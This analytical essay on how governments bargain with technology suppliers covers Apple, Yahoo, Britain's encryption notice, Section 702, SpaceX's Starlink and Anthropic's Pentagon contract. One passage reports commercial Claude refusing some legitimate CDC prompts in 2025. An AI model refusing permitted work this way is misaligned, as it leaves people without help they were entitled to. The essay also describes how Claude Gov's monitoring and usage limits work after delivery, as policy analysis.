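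Fagre and Wells found that investors had less bargaining power when rival suppliers could do the same work. In an analysis of raw materials, Moran adds that it matters which stage of production those rivals can enter. Many people could grow bananas, but few could ship and distribute them. The United Fruit Company therefore sold many of its Central American plantations to local growers and governments but kept control of shipping and distribution, leaving the growers to bear the swings in supply and demand. Bolivia nationalized its tin mines after its 1952 revolution but still had to send the ore to smelters in England and Texas that the former owners controlled. In copper and oil, the main barrier to competition was the deposit itself, so a state that took the mine or well gained control of the most valuable stage of production.

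High rents, meaning profits well above what an investor needs to stay, gave states the largest reason to act. The amendment that nationalized Anaconda's and Kennecott's mines in Chile also nationalized Cerro de Pasco's Andina mine. Andina was just as immovable, but it was new and had no long record of high profits for Chile to deduct from compensation, and Chile agreed to pay Cerro for it.

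## Apple, Yahoo and orders to assist investigators

A government that wants something from a phone or an email service can order the company to help, without taking it over as Chile took over its copper mines. An order may require the company to hand over what it already holds, such as a customer's stored messages, or to build something new, such as software that defeats the security of its own products. A state might similarly order an AI developer to hand over users' conversations or to retrain its model.

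Apple has fought orders to assist investigators in the United States and Britain, and Yahoo fought them in an American court that sits in secret. In all three disputes, the product was embedded in the public's daily life rather than in the state's own work. Investigators did not need iPhones to do their jobs, so Apple lacked the protection that a customer's switching costs can give a supplier. It had to rely on the courts, the design of its products and public opinion.

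### The San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015 a married couple shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of the attackers, Syed Rizwan Farook, had used for his job with the county. Apple gave the FBI the phone's backups from its servers, but the latest had been made about six weeks before the attack. Anything newer was on the phone itself, which was locked with a passcode and might erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

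On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to supply software that would switch off the automatic erasure, let the FBI send guesses from a computer instead of typing them by hand, and remove the delays between guesses. The FBI would then try every combination. According to Apple's security guide, each guess took about 80 milliseconds to test, so testing all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take less than 15 minutes. Apple could write the software to run only on this phone, and could keep the phone on its own premises while the FBI sent guesses from elsewhere.

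The judge acted under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court had relied on it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the investigation, how much the order burdened it, and whether the FBI could manage without its help. The telephone company already used such recording devices in its own business, so the order placed little burden on it, whereas Apple would have had to write a program it had chosen not to create.

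Apple asked the judge to cancel the order. It argued that Congress had debated whether to make companies unlock encrypted devices and had not required it, and that a court could not use an old procedural law to impose that requirement. It estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to write the software, and it expected many more demands to follow, since the Manhattan district attorney alone was holding 175 locked phones. Apple also argued that computer code is speech, so forcing the company to write code it thought dangerous would breach the First Amendment, and that conscripting a company with so little connection to the crime would deny it due process. The government replied that the burden was small for a company of Apple's size, and that Apple had created the burden itself by designing phones that investigators could not open even with a search warrant.

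On 29 February James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in the Eastern District of New York, ruled for Apple in a separate drug case. As Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the judge held that prosecutors were asking the courts for a power that Congress had decided not to grant. He refused the order even though the phone ran older software that Apple could already get past without writing anything new, and prosecutors counted at least 70 earlier cases in which Apple had helped. The ruling therefore depended more on whether any statute authorised the demand than on whether Apple had to build something. Rozenshtein adds that the All Writs Act fills gaps in procedure and gives the government no independent power to compel production. The government would have a stronger case under a statute that expressly grants such a power.

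Orenstein also rejected an argument that Apple remained connected to the phone because it licensed the software to users instead of selling it. That argument may return in a dispute over AI, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers has far more control over it than Apple had over a phone held as evidence.

Neither case set a precedent, because no appeals court ruled on the question and a magistrate judge's decision does not bind other courts. On 21 March, the day before the hearing in California, the government announced that an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it had the data and asked the judge to cancel the order. The New York prosecutors appealed, then withdrew in April after someone gave them the passcode. In the California case, the FBI had found a better outside option in a private firm that sold the access Apple refused to build.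 In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not tried every avenue within the bureau before it went to court.

Apple fought this case publicly. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, published a letter to customers as soon as the judge issued the order, and other large technology companies filed briefs in support. Even so, in a Pew survey that month, 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it should not. But the publicity turned a dispute about one phone into a test case for all phones, so the government stood to lose more if the ruling went against it.

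Apple could not leave its home country to escape the order. Its best protection was a 2014 redesign of the iPhone's software, which left the company with no way past the passcode. From then on, investigators who wanted the contents of a locked phone had to ask Apple to build a tool, and that request is harder to justify in court than one for stored files. The iPhone's popularity supported Apple's warning that a tool for one phone would endanger many others, but it also gave prosecutors across the country a reason to want the tool.

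### Yahoo's secret challenge

Yahoo could not appeal to the public. The Protect America Act of August 2007 let the US government issue directives ordering communications companies to help it collect the messages of people it reasonably believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each person. Yahoo, then one of the world's largest email providers, refused to obey several directives, arguing that they violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. The government took the company to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in secret, and won in April 2008.

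Yahoo still did not comply while it sought to appeal. The government then asked the court to fine it at least $250,000 a day, with the amount doubling every week. Four weeks of refusal would have cost about $26 million, and the next four about $420 million. The total would have passed Yahoo's 2007 profit of $660 million in the ninth week. Yahoo began to comply in May 2008 and continued its appeal.

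Yahoo lost its appeal in August. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review held that the government needed no warrant to collect foreign intelligence from people it believed to be abroad, and that its safeguards made the searches reasonable. The Protect America Act had lapsed in February, but the court held that directives issued while it was in force were still binding. The government had shown some of its procedures only to the judges, so Yahoo had to challenge them without seeing them.

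When the court published its opinion in January 2009, it removed Yahoo's name. The New York Times identified the company in June 2013. Yahoo then pressed for the release of the record, and in 2014 the government declassified about 1,500 pages, including the threat of fines. For five years, Yahoo could not tell its customers that it had resisted, or ask legislators or other companies for help. Under the rule for reopening a safety condition, political trouble is one of the burdens a state bears when it forces a change, and secrecy removed nearly all of that burden.

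Yahoo had little it could withdraw, short of closing its email service. It held the messages in a form it could read, so the case concerned access to existing messages. Its many users made it worth pursuing but gave it no bargaining power, because they did not know about the dispute.

A later order made it harder to distinguish handing over data from building a tool. Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had obeyed a secret government demand in 2015 by having its engineers write software to search all incoming email for particular information. Yahoo called the report misleading. According to The New York Times, the engineers had adapted a filter Yahoo already used against spam and child abuse images. If so, the order required much less new work than Apple would have had to do in 2016, and a company would find it harder to object to the burden. An AI developer that monitors its customers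 to enforce its own safety conditions has a similar capability, which a state could try to redirect.

### Britain's order over encrypted backups

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 expressly lets the home secretary give a telecommunications operator a "technical capability notice". Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, explain that a notice obliges the operator to develop and maintain the ability to help with later warrants, but does not itself authorise surveillance. The required capabilities can include removing encryption that the operator has applied. The operator can ask for a review and ultimately appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases, but must not disclose the notice without the home secretary's permission.

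Apple's notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, its online storage service. With it off, Apple keeps the keys to customers' backups in its data centres and can open the backups when it receives a valid order. With it on, only the customer's own devices hold the keys to most of the data, so Apple cannot hand that data over in readable form. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had demanded the ability to access this data worldwide. Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain the same month.

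Journalists disagree about whether this withdrawal amounted to compliance. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* presents it as an alternative to complying with the order, whereas Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. The answer depends on what the notice required. Removing the feature in Britain could not satisfy a demand for data from around the world, but it let Apple open new British customers' backups and produce them under a warrant.

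Apple put little pressure on the British government by withdrawing the feature, because the government did not want its citizens to have that protection and Apple went on selling phones there. The oil companies that moved their drilling rigs out of Canada, by contrast, took away something the Canadian government needed. Withdrawing the feature did let Apple keep its public promise never to build a "backdoor", or hidden way into its products.

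Apple's stronger source of leverage was its home government, and Vernon's mining companies had also turned to theirs. Donald Trump said the British demand was like something you might hear about in China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. In July 2025 the Financial Times quoted a British technology official who expected that the Home Office would have to back down. On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data.

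The relief was partial. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* cites a Financial Times report from October 2025 that Britain had withdrawn the first notice and issued a second, aimed at British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's original claim because circumstances had changed. Two senior British figures had told the newspaper that Washington was by then no longer pressing Britain to drop the order. If these reports are right, the American government supported Apple only where this served its own interest in American data, and left British customers to the courts. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

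The duty of secrecy helped the British government less than it had helped the American government against Yahoo, because people in or near government talked to reporters. It still limited what Apple could say. Two American legislators complained in a letter that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US attorney general, the vice president and their staff but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress (quoted in the tribunal's judgment, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). Britain could therefore influence which American politicians heard Apple's side. In September 2026 Apple argued that the official silence prevented meaningful public discussion (Levytam, *Apple Challenges UK Secrecy Over iCloud Encryption Order*, 2026).

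On 19 November the judges confirmed that the home secretary had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that even confirming the notice would damage national security. It submitted a witness statement saying that an inquiry into the leaks had identified no government source. The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the statement gave no detail of the inquiry. The judges inferred that officials had authorised the briefings behind the newspaper reports, and found that confirmation would add little to what hostile actors already knew. Keenan and Basri say this was the first time a British court had publicly confirmed a specific surveillance-related order against the government's wishes.

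As of late November 2026, the notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. It expects to hear arguments on that question in the first half of 2027, partly in private. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) sets out two of Apple's grounds: that the 2016 act does not let ministers regulate the privacy features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with the right to privacy more than its purpose requires. New customers in Britain still cannot turn the setting on. Existing users there will have to turn it off to keep their accounts, but Apple has not set a deadline. The setting remains available elsewhere, though it may be restricted in mainland China, where a local company operates iCloud.

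The number of people affected strengthened the case for openness. Martin cites the information security lecturer Andrew Dwyer, who argued that a notice that could remove encryption from millions of people differs from a live operation against a suspect and should not have the same secrecy. But the number of people affected also supports the government's claim to authority. After the ruling, a government spokesperson insisted that elected governments and judges, not "the boardrooms of technology companies", must make decisions about public safety. The Pentagon could make the same argument against a private company's limits on military AI, whether or not the company has sunk any costs.

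### Section 702 and AI developers

In July 2008, while Yahoo's appeal was pending, Congress replaced the law that Yahoo was fighting with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Like the old law, Section 702 let the government compel American communications providers to help it monitor foreigners abroad. The surveillance also collected messages that Americans sent to targets. Each year the surveillance court reviewed the government's general rules for choosing targets and handling the data. Once the court approved the rules, the government could send directives to providers without asking a judge to approve each target.

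Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, according to *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), a briefing by the American privacy group EPIC. The surveillance continues because the court's last approval remains in force, just as the directives to Yahoo did after their statute expired. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that agencies can go on collecting until 17 March 2027. Companies must still hand over data until then, though McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that some lawmakers feared providers would use the lapse to challenge their orders in court.

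Supporters of the programme want Congress to renew it before the newly elected members take their seats. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, expects the next Congress to pass a very different version. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want changes first and have long sought a warrant requirement.

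The version Congress passes may settle who counts as a provider. Until 2024 the law covered telephone companies, email services, remote computing services and other communications businesses with access to messages. A company whose name remains secret argued that one of its services fell outside this list. The surveillance court agreed, and so did the court of review, in a ruling that the national security blog emptywheel (2023) quotes. The court held that the particular service counts and "nothing else about the provider", so a company may have to assist with one of its products and not with another.

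Congress reversed the effect of that victory in April 2024 with an amendment that extended the definition to any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or might be used to. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that opposes the change, reports that the government wanted to reach the type of provider that had won in court, which The New York Times identified as a data centre for cloud computing. The wording covers far more than data centres, because most businesses have a router or a server, though it exempts hotels, libraries, restaurants and a few other establishments. The institute warns that a firm unable to separate out one target's messages might have to give the National Security Agency direct access to its equipment.

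The Justice Department promised in 2024 to use the wider definition only for the type of provider in the court case. That promise does not bind a later administration, and in February 2026 the Brennan Center noted that Congress had still not corrected the text. Unlike Yahoo, the company in this case won, and the state responded by rewriting the rule for a range of businesses, including many that had never received a directive. The political bargaining model describes this kind of response better than hold-up does.

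The wider definition appears to cover AI developers, because a company that runs a chatbot provides a service and its servers receive and store what users write. Even the older wording may cover them, since federal law defines a remote computing service as one that offers computer storage or processing to the public over a network. Under the court of review's approach, coverage could vary between a developer's products. The case for coverage is clearest for a chatbot on the developer's own servers and weakest for a model that customers download and run themselves, because the developer has no access to their equipment or conversations. No directive to an AI developer has become public, but Yahoo's example shows that one can stay secret for a long time. It is also unclear whether the government could serve a first directive on a new company now that the statute has lapsed.

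A directive can demand only the information, facilities or assistance that the government needs to collect a foreign target's communications. A developer could have to hand over stored conversations, and perhaps build a way to copy new ones as they arrive. It would not have to supply its model to an agency, drop a usage policy or retrain the model for military work. A developer that refused to let an agency use its model for surveillance could still have to deliver its users' conversations, which the agency could then analyse with a competitor's model.

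## SpaceX: a supplier the state could not easily replace

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, can withhold far more of what the state needs for its own work than Apple or Yahoo could. It flies NASA's astronauts, launches American military satellites and runs Starlink, a network of thousands of satellites that provides internet access almost anywhere. Governments came to depend on SpaceX faster than competitors could catch up, so its bargaining position improved after it invested, whereas Vernon's theory predicts that it would weaken.

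### Starlink in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack cut off a satellite service that Ukraine's army relied on. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, appealed to Musk online, and within hours Musk told him that Starlink was active over the country. The first terminals arrived days later. By July 2023 Ukraine's army, hospitals, businesses and aid groups were using more than 42,000 of them, according to a New York Times investigation that the Deccan Herald republished. Soldiers said the time between finding a target and hitting it had fallen from nearly 20 minutes to about one.

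SpaceX knows where each terminal is and can refuse to connect it outside an approved area, a practice called geofencing. As Ukrainian units advanced in the autumn of 2022, they moved out of coverage, and Fedorov and army officers had to message Musk and SpaceX employees to ask for service. Fedorov said the company responded "very promptly".

In September 2022 Ukraine wanted Starlink coverage near Crimea so that it could steer an explosive-filled sea drone into Russian warships at Sevastopol. Musk refused, and later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", as quoted in Fortune (2023). Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered existing coverage disabled, but conceded that this was wrong after Musk said there had never been any coverage there.

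*Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried by Daily Asian Age, describes a more drastic step at about the same time. Three people said Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. One of them dated the order to 30 September 2022, and at least a hundred terminals lost service. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser said troops then failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. Ukraine later recaptured both Beryslav and Kherson. Musk had written a few months before the report, "We would never do such a thing," and SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error.

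If the three sources are right, the Kherson order is better evidence of a supplier's power than the refusal over Crimea. Any company can decline to extend its service, but in Kherson SpaceX cut off a service soldiers were using in battle, without warning them. Ukrainian officials phoned the Pentagon in alarm and got few explanations.

Musk's motives were partly commercial. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observed that a commercial service has its own interest in staying "out of the crosshairs" (Davis 2023, *Elon Musk's Control of Starlink Gives Him Unchecked Power over Elected Governments*). But the three people who described the Kherson order believed that Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation, and some senior American officials shared that fear.

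### The bill and the Pentagon contract

On 8 September 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon in a letter that it could not keep funding Starlink in Ukraine. It asked the Pentagon to take over, at a cost of more than $120 million for the rest of the year and close to $400 million for the next 12 months, according to a CNN report on KRDO's site. SpaceX presented its contribution as a donation, but its own documents showed that others had helped pay for 85% of the 20,000 terminals then in Ukraine (Militarnyi's *SpaceX asks Pentagon to pay further for Starlink services*).

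Musk made the threat public on 14 October and dropped it a day later, saying "The hell with it". *Elon Musk retreats from demand for help with funding Starlink in Ukraine* (Barton, 2022) reports that in the meantime the Pentagon had said it was talking to SpaceX and looking at other options. The Pentagon had few alternatives, so the prospect of public blame for cutting off a country under attack probably did more than the Pentagon's statement to change Musk's mind. SpaceX was less patient over individual bills, and late that year about 1,300 terminals stopped working because Ukraine could not pay the monthly charge of $2,500 for each, about $3.25 million in all.

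On 1 June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed a contract to buy Starlink services for Ukraine (Inquirer Technology's *SpaceX's Starlink wins Pentagon contract for satellite services to Ukraine* (2023)). The New York Times reported that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. Four months earlier Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, had said that the company never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps to prevent such use. The deal freed the Pentagon from SpaceX's geographic limits, but only for about 1% of the terminals in the country. A second contract, in December 2024, raised the number of Ukrainian terminals connected to Starshield, the encrypted military version of Starlink, from 500 to 3,000 (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield* (2024)).

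SpaceX gave up control over where some terminals worked, as the obsolescing bargain would predict, but it was paid for doing so. Chile's copper companies lost both control and profits.

### The quarrel of June 2025

On 5 June 2025 President Trump and Musk, who had recently left a post as his adviser, argued in public over a spending bill. Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk answered that SpaceX would begin "decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately", according to PBS's *Musk backs off threat to decommission Dragon space capsule* (2025). As Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter that month, Dragon was the only American spacecraft that could carry astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA had a contract worth about $5 billion for Dragon flights.

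Musk withdrew the threat within hours, after another user suggested the two men cool off. "Ok, we won't decommission Dragon," he wrote, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceX could begin 'decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft'* (2025). Reuters later reported that the original post had worried NASA's lawyers, who considered whether it amounted to notice of ending the contract.

Trump's threat lasted a little longer. On 9 June an official at the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's purchasing, asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies for "scorecards" on their SpaceX contracts. Each scorecard was to list the contract's value and any competitor that could do the work (*Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut*, 2025). The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had concluded most of the contracts were essential to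 the Pentagon and NASA (Semafor, *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat*, 2025).

In effect, the administration's review found that its alternatives to SpaceX were poor. SpaceX had no good alternative to the government either, since it stood to lose about $22 billion in federal contracts, which may be why Musk backed down so fast. The review also covered only existing contracts, and a president who cannot cancel those can still award the next programme to another company.

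### An operated service and a delivered product

A government that buys a truck or a missile can keep using it after a quarrel with the manufacturer, at least until it needs spare parts. Chile could likewise keep mining copper after it nationalized the mines. But a customer's Starlink terminals stop working as soon as SpaceX disconnects them, even though the customer owns them. SpaceX also has to keep replacing its satellites, which it designs to last only about three and a half years. A state that seized Starlink would therefore also need SpaceX's engineers and rockets.

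The satellites are a large sunk cost, but they pass over many countries and earn money in all of them. Losing one government as a customer would leave most of their value intact, so no single customer can use the investment as leverage. An operator can also change its terms while a customer is using the service. It can see how and where people use their terminals, cut off one region but not the next, or move a particular use into a more expensive category.

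SpaceX reportedly did the last of these during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. American forces were using Starlink to guide LUCAS drones, cheap aircraft that circle a target area and then dive and explode. *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (Jeans, 2026) reports that SpaceX executives told the Pentagon it was paying about $5,000 per terminal for service worth closer to $25,000. Pentagon officials objected that SpaceX had designed the higher monthly fee for aircraft, whereas a drone on a one-way flight needs a connection for only minutes or hours. The Pentagon paid anyway, and the cost of each drone nearly doubled from about $30,000. Musk called the report "false" and a Pentagon spokesman called it "wrong", but neither gave details, and Jeans had seen Pentagon documents and spoken to people involved.

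On that account, the dispute was hold-up with the roles reversed. The Pentagon had built a weapon around SpaceX's network and was in the middle of a war, so switching suppliers was hardest when SpaceX asked for more money. But SpaceX used its bargaining power to raise a price. It had once tried to stop Ukraine from using Starlink in attacks, and it was now arguing over the fee for an American attack drone. A supplier that is hard to replace can enforce a safety condition, but it may prefer to charge for the use instead of restricting it.

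An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers operates a service, much as SpaceX does. A copy installed on the state's own classified computers is closer to a delivered product. But even a developer that hosts its own model is easier to replace than SpaceX. A government that falls out with one frontier developer can turn to several others, while Jeans found no comparable alternative to Starlink, whose roughly 10,000 satellites make up more than 60% of those in orbit.

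### How Washington limits SpaceX

SpaceX needs government permission for much of what it does. American regulators decide how many satellites it may deploy, and had approved up to 7,500 by June 2023, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Chicago. Selling to a foreign army can require approval too. In August 2025 the State Department cleared a possible $150 million sale of Starlink services and support to Ukraine and notified Congress (SatNews, *US State Department approves Starlink satellite services to Ukraine*, 2025). Governments can also write better contracts. After the Crimea story broke, Frank Kendall, then US Air Force secretary, asked whether future contracts should state explicitly that the military might use what it buys in war (Copp, *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?*, 2023).

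By 2026 it was hard to tell whether Musk or the White House had the final say over Ukraine's use of Starlink. Musk let Ukraine use it on Ukrainian territory, including the parts Russia occupied, but not inside Russia. On 28 July President Volodymyr Zelensky asked Trump to help get Musk's permission to use it for strikes there, and Trump did not commit himself (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley (2026), in *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat*). A month later the Financial Times reported that Musk was open to the idea but that the White House would have to approve it. Three sources said Musk was still against it (Taradiuk and Zadorozhnyy (2026), in *Musk opposes allowing Ukraine to use Starlink for strikes on Russia*). Ukraine may therefore have needed approval from both Musk and the White House, without having either.

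Then, on the night of 13 October, Starshield terminals on Ukraine's fast-moving drones began to lose their connection. Service returned by 15 October, but only for terminals moving at up to 160 kilometres an hour. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order to limit the service had come from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior official denied that Trump had asked for it, and the White House blamed a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). Musk said that the use of Starshield was up to the American government.

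In November, Zelensky reported new disruption, telling journalists that the cap now applied over Russian-occupied territory, where Ukraine's interceptor drones usually meet incoming Russian ones (Hourani, 2026, *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack*). SpaceX told Ukraine's defence ministry that it was imposing no restrictions. Katola (2026) wrote in *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* that senior Ukrainian officials saw the cap as pressure during peace talks and that the Pentagon had not explained it. In mid-November, two Ukrainian soldiers said the limits were still in force (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*).

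If Reuters' sources are right, the White House could give SpaceX orders, so it did not need to end the company's control of the network. The Pentagon contracts had made some of Ukraine's terminals less dependent on Musk's decisions and more dependent on Washington's. An AI developer's home government could gain the power to restrict or suspend a model in the same way, and a foreign customer would then have to worry about both the developer and the government.

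### Paying for alternatives

States have also responded to dependence on SpaceX by funding its competitors. In 2022 the European Union set aside €2.4 billion for its own satellite network, partly out of distrust of Musk. Taiwan, worried by his business interests in China, made a deal in 2023 with OneWeb, a smaller satellite network. The Pentagon has begun to do the same. In August 2026 it gave three smaller companies contracts for satellites that track aircraft, a job it had already turned to SpaceX for (Novelly, 2026, *Officials hedge SpaceX aircraft-tracking satellite bet with three smaller company contracts*). *The Future of the Space Data Network* (Pearl, 2026) urges the US Space Force to require open standards for its planned communications network, so that satellites from different companies can work together.

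Alternatives to SpaceX are developing slowly. Congress's auditors found in November 2026 that the companies that build American military satellites were already stretched thin (DefenseScoop's *Space industrial base stretched thin amid low-orbit satellite constellation shift, GAO says* (2026)). Amazon, which had no satellites in orbit in mid-2023, was by then preparing to launch 40 on a single rocket, according to headlines alongside SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026). At 40 a launch, a competitor would need 250 launches to match Starlink's 10,000 satellites, and more to replace those that wore out in the meantime. OneWeb's owner, Eutelsat, had 32 replacement satellites ready to launch on a SpaceX rocket at the end of November.

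## Anthropic and the Pentagon: the terms from 2024 to February 2026

Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon used on its classified networks, so Anthropic, like SpaceX, was hard to replace. But Anthropic could not cut off its customer as SpaceX can, because it delivered finished copies of its model, which the Pentagon and its contractors ran themselves.

The most reliable account of the deal is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026). It sets out the facts that neither side disputed. Much of its technical detail comes from sworn statements by Anthropic's staff, which the government had every reason to challenge but did not. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), from a second lawsuit, adds details from the company's side.

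### How Claude reached classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024 through other companies. Amazon, which had been building secure computing systems for the intelligence agencies since 2013, invested billions of dollars in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). In 2024 Palantir, a data analysis company and longtime defence contractor, agreed to offer Claude on systems that military and spy agencies already used. Anthropic therefore did not have to pay for its own classified network, which limited the investment it could lose in a dispute.

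In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI won contracts with the same ceiling that summer, PBS reported, but Anthropic was the first approved for classified networks.

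In August Anthropic also agreed to supply civilian agencies for a dollar each. That price makes sense for a supplier that expects to gain bargaining power as agencies come to depend on it. Vernon predicted the opposite. But Anthropic may simply have wanted goodwill in Washington.

The Pentagon's access always came with a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. Anthropic called these prohibitions its red lines. The policy was otherwise looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection.

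This looseness was not simply a concession that the Pentagon extracted once it had Claude. Anthropic says in its brief that the policy already had a special government addendum when the Pentagon began using Claude Gov. To the company's knowledge, the Pentagon did not object to the two prohibitions then, and it later embedded the models in its operations and expanded their use. The prohibitions were also in force when the Pentagon granted the security clearance.

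### What Anthropic could control after delivery

The ordinary commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. The court's findings and Anthropic's brief show that at least two of them are weaker in Claude Gov.

| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model towards the conduct it wants | Anthropic trains it with different guardrails, so that it will work with classified material |
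| Monitoring | Software detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Software scores the risk of each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Usage policy | Customers accept a list of prohibited uses | Customers accept a shorter list, which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce |

After Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon, the model does not change or degrade on its own, and Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The district court therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an officer used Claude to plan a surveillance programme that the policy prohibited, Anthropic would learn of it only if somebody told the company.

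Training is the only safeguard that still works on a closed network. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restricted the two prohibited uses through safeguards built into its models as well as through its contracts. This is compatible with the court's finding, which concerned the usage policy, not the model's training. But it is unclear how far Claude Gov's training would lead it to refuse either use.

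In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The incident showed how limits trained into a model can obstruct legitimate work. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The government's lawyers later cited the incident as a reason to distrust the company, though the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic had handled it.

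Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one completely, whereas a software company can fix a fault with an update. The Pentagon and the companies that host the model then test it on prompts that imitate real tasks, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. After a quarrel, the Pentagon would be technically able to keep running its existing copy, but it could not produce the successor. Anthropic's bargaining power therefore came mainly from models it had not yet delivered, like that of the chemical firms that staged their investments so they would have something new to offer.

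### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude for "all lawful uses".

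Anthropic dates this demand to September, two months after the $200 million agreement. Astral Codex Ten dates it to January 2026, when the dispute was becoming public, but the court's findings support the earlier date. GenAI.mil launched in December, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It objected to autonomous warfare because Claude could make mistakes that kill civilians or American troops, though better models might one day resolve that concern. On surveillance, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI can combine location records, browsing histories and social ties, each harmless alone, into a detailed portrait of any American. Existing law did not anticipate this, so a promise to act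 lawfully would not rule out what Anthropic feared. Resolving this objection would require new legislation.

From 4 December Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. While they were negotiating, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, turned the demand into general policy. His AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), dated 9 January, directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. It also directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

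Two other instructions in the memorandum affected the Pentagon's dependence on suppliers. Hegseth wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. An old copy of Claude would quickly lose its value under that rule, so the Pentagon would need a continuing relationship with at least one frontier developer. But Hegseth also ordered programme managers to buy modular systems whose parts other companies could replace without the main contractor's help, which would make it easier to switch developers.

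Hegseth also wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not behave quite as intended. Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons depended on the opposite judgement, at least where a mistake could kill people.

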